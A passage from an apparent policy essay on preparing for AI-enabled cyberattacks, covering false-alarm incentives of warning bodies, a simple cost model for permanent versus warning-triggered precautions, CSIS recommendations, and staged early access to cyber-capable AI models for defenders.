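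Finally, a body whose job is to warn may find it safest to warn all the time. The Department of Homeland Security introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism in 2002. In nine years, the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. The department replaced the scale in 2011 with alerts that expire on a stated date, but it later renewed its general bulletins repeatedly.

Easterly's council would face the same temptation, since it would look for the most dangerous plausible explanation every week. Suppose two weeks a year contain a real jump, and the council catches 80% of them but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 50 weeks. It would raise about four alarms a year, fewer than two of them correct. That many false alarms would be tolerable if an alarm led to a further test, but ruinous if it led to a ban. The council could protect its credibility by giving every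 alarm a probability and an end date, and by publishing its record once secrecy was no longer needed.

### Measures that help whatever happens

A government could also put less effort into predicting jumps and more into making networks hard to break into. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue for both reducing surprise and making society more resilient. Easterly thinks the United States' problem is less cybersecurity than poor software quality, which forecasts would not fix.

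Which approach is better depends on the precaution. Suppose one costs *C* a year to keep in place and would avert a loss of *V* if an attack came, and the chance of an attack in any year is *p*. Someone who waits for a warning saves money in quiet times but is unprotected when the warning fails. Let *h* be the share of attacks that a timely warning precedes, and *a* the share of the time that an alarm is in force. Keeping the precaution in place permanently is then better than waiting if

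(1 − *h*)*pV* > (1 − *a*)*C*.

The left side is the expected loss from attacks that come without warning, and the right side is the money saved by waiting. If *V* is 50, *p* is 20%, *h* is 60% and *a* is 30%, precautions that cost less than about 5.7 a year should be permanent. Those that cost between 5.7 and 20 should wait for a warning, and those that cost more than 20 are not worthwhile.

The result is different for a precaution that takes longer to install than a warning allows. Here *h* is zero, so waiting achieves nothing and the precaution is worth having permanently at any cost below 10. If each costs 8, an organisation should wait for a warning before adding night staff, whom it could hire within days, but should start replacing an old control system now. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the decision to make slow, expensive repairs depends least on forecasts.

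CSIS mostly recommends permanent measures. It wants every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences within a few months, and AI tools to search continuously for flaws and attacks. It also wants Congress to fund repairs for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, which can't easily pay for them. CSIS concedes that the best results for AI defence still come from pilots and controlled settings, and that attackers could move faster than defenders during the transition. The June order partly addresses this problem by directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

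Staged access gives defenders a model before everyone else. The clearest example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Defenders got a short head start, because Kimi K3, which also finished AISI's corporate range, came out just over three months later.

Three months is long enough to find and fix many flaws in a program, as Mozilla did with Firefox, but a fix protects only the people who install it. If software makers fix 80% of the flaws a model can find and users install 70% of those fixes in time, 44% of the flaws remain open to attack. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, so organisations that install updates slowly may be worse off for a while. Rosen and Covino therefore say that limiting access to a model gives defenders an advantage only if agencies also share information fast enough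 for defenders to patch.

Staged access is the shortest path from test result to action that anyone has used so far, because the company that ran the test could act on it without waiting for a government. It still depends on warning, since Anthropic could hold Mythos Preview back only after learning what it could do. It also lets a company decide which countries, hospitals and power companies get access first. Under the June order, the government would help choose them, using rules that outsiders can't read.
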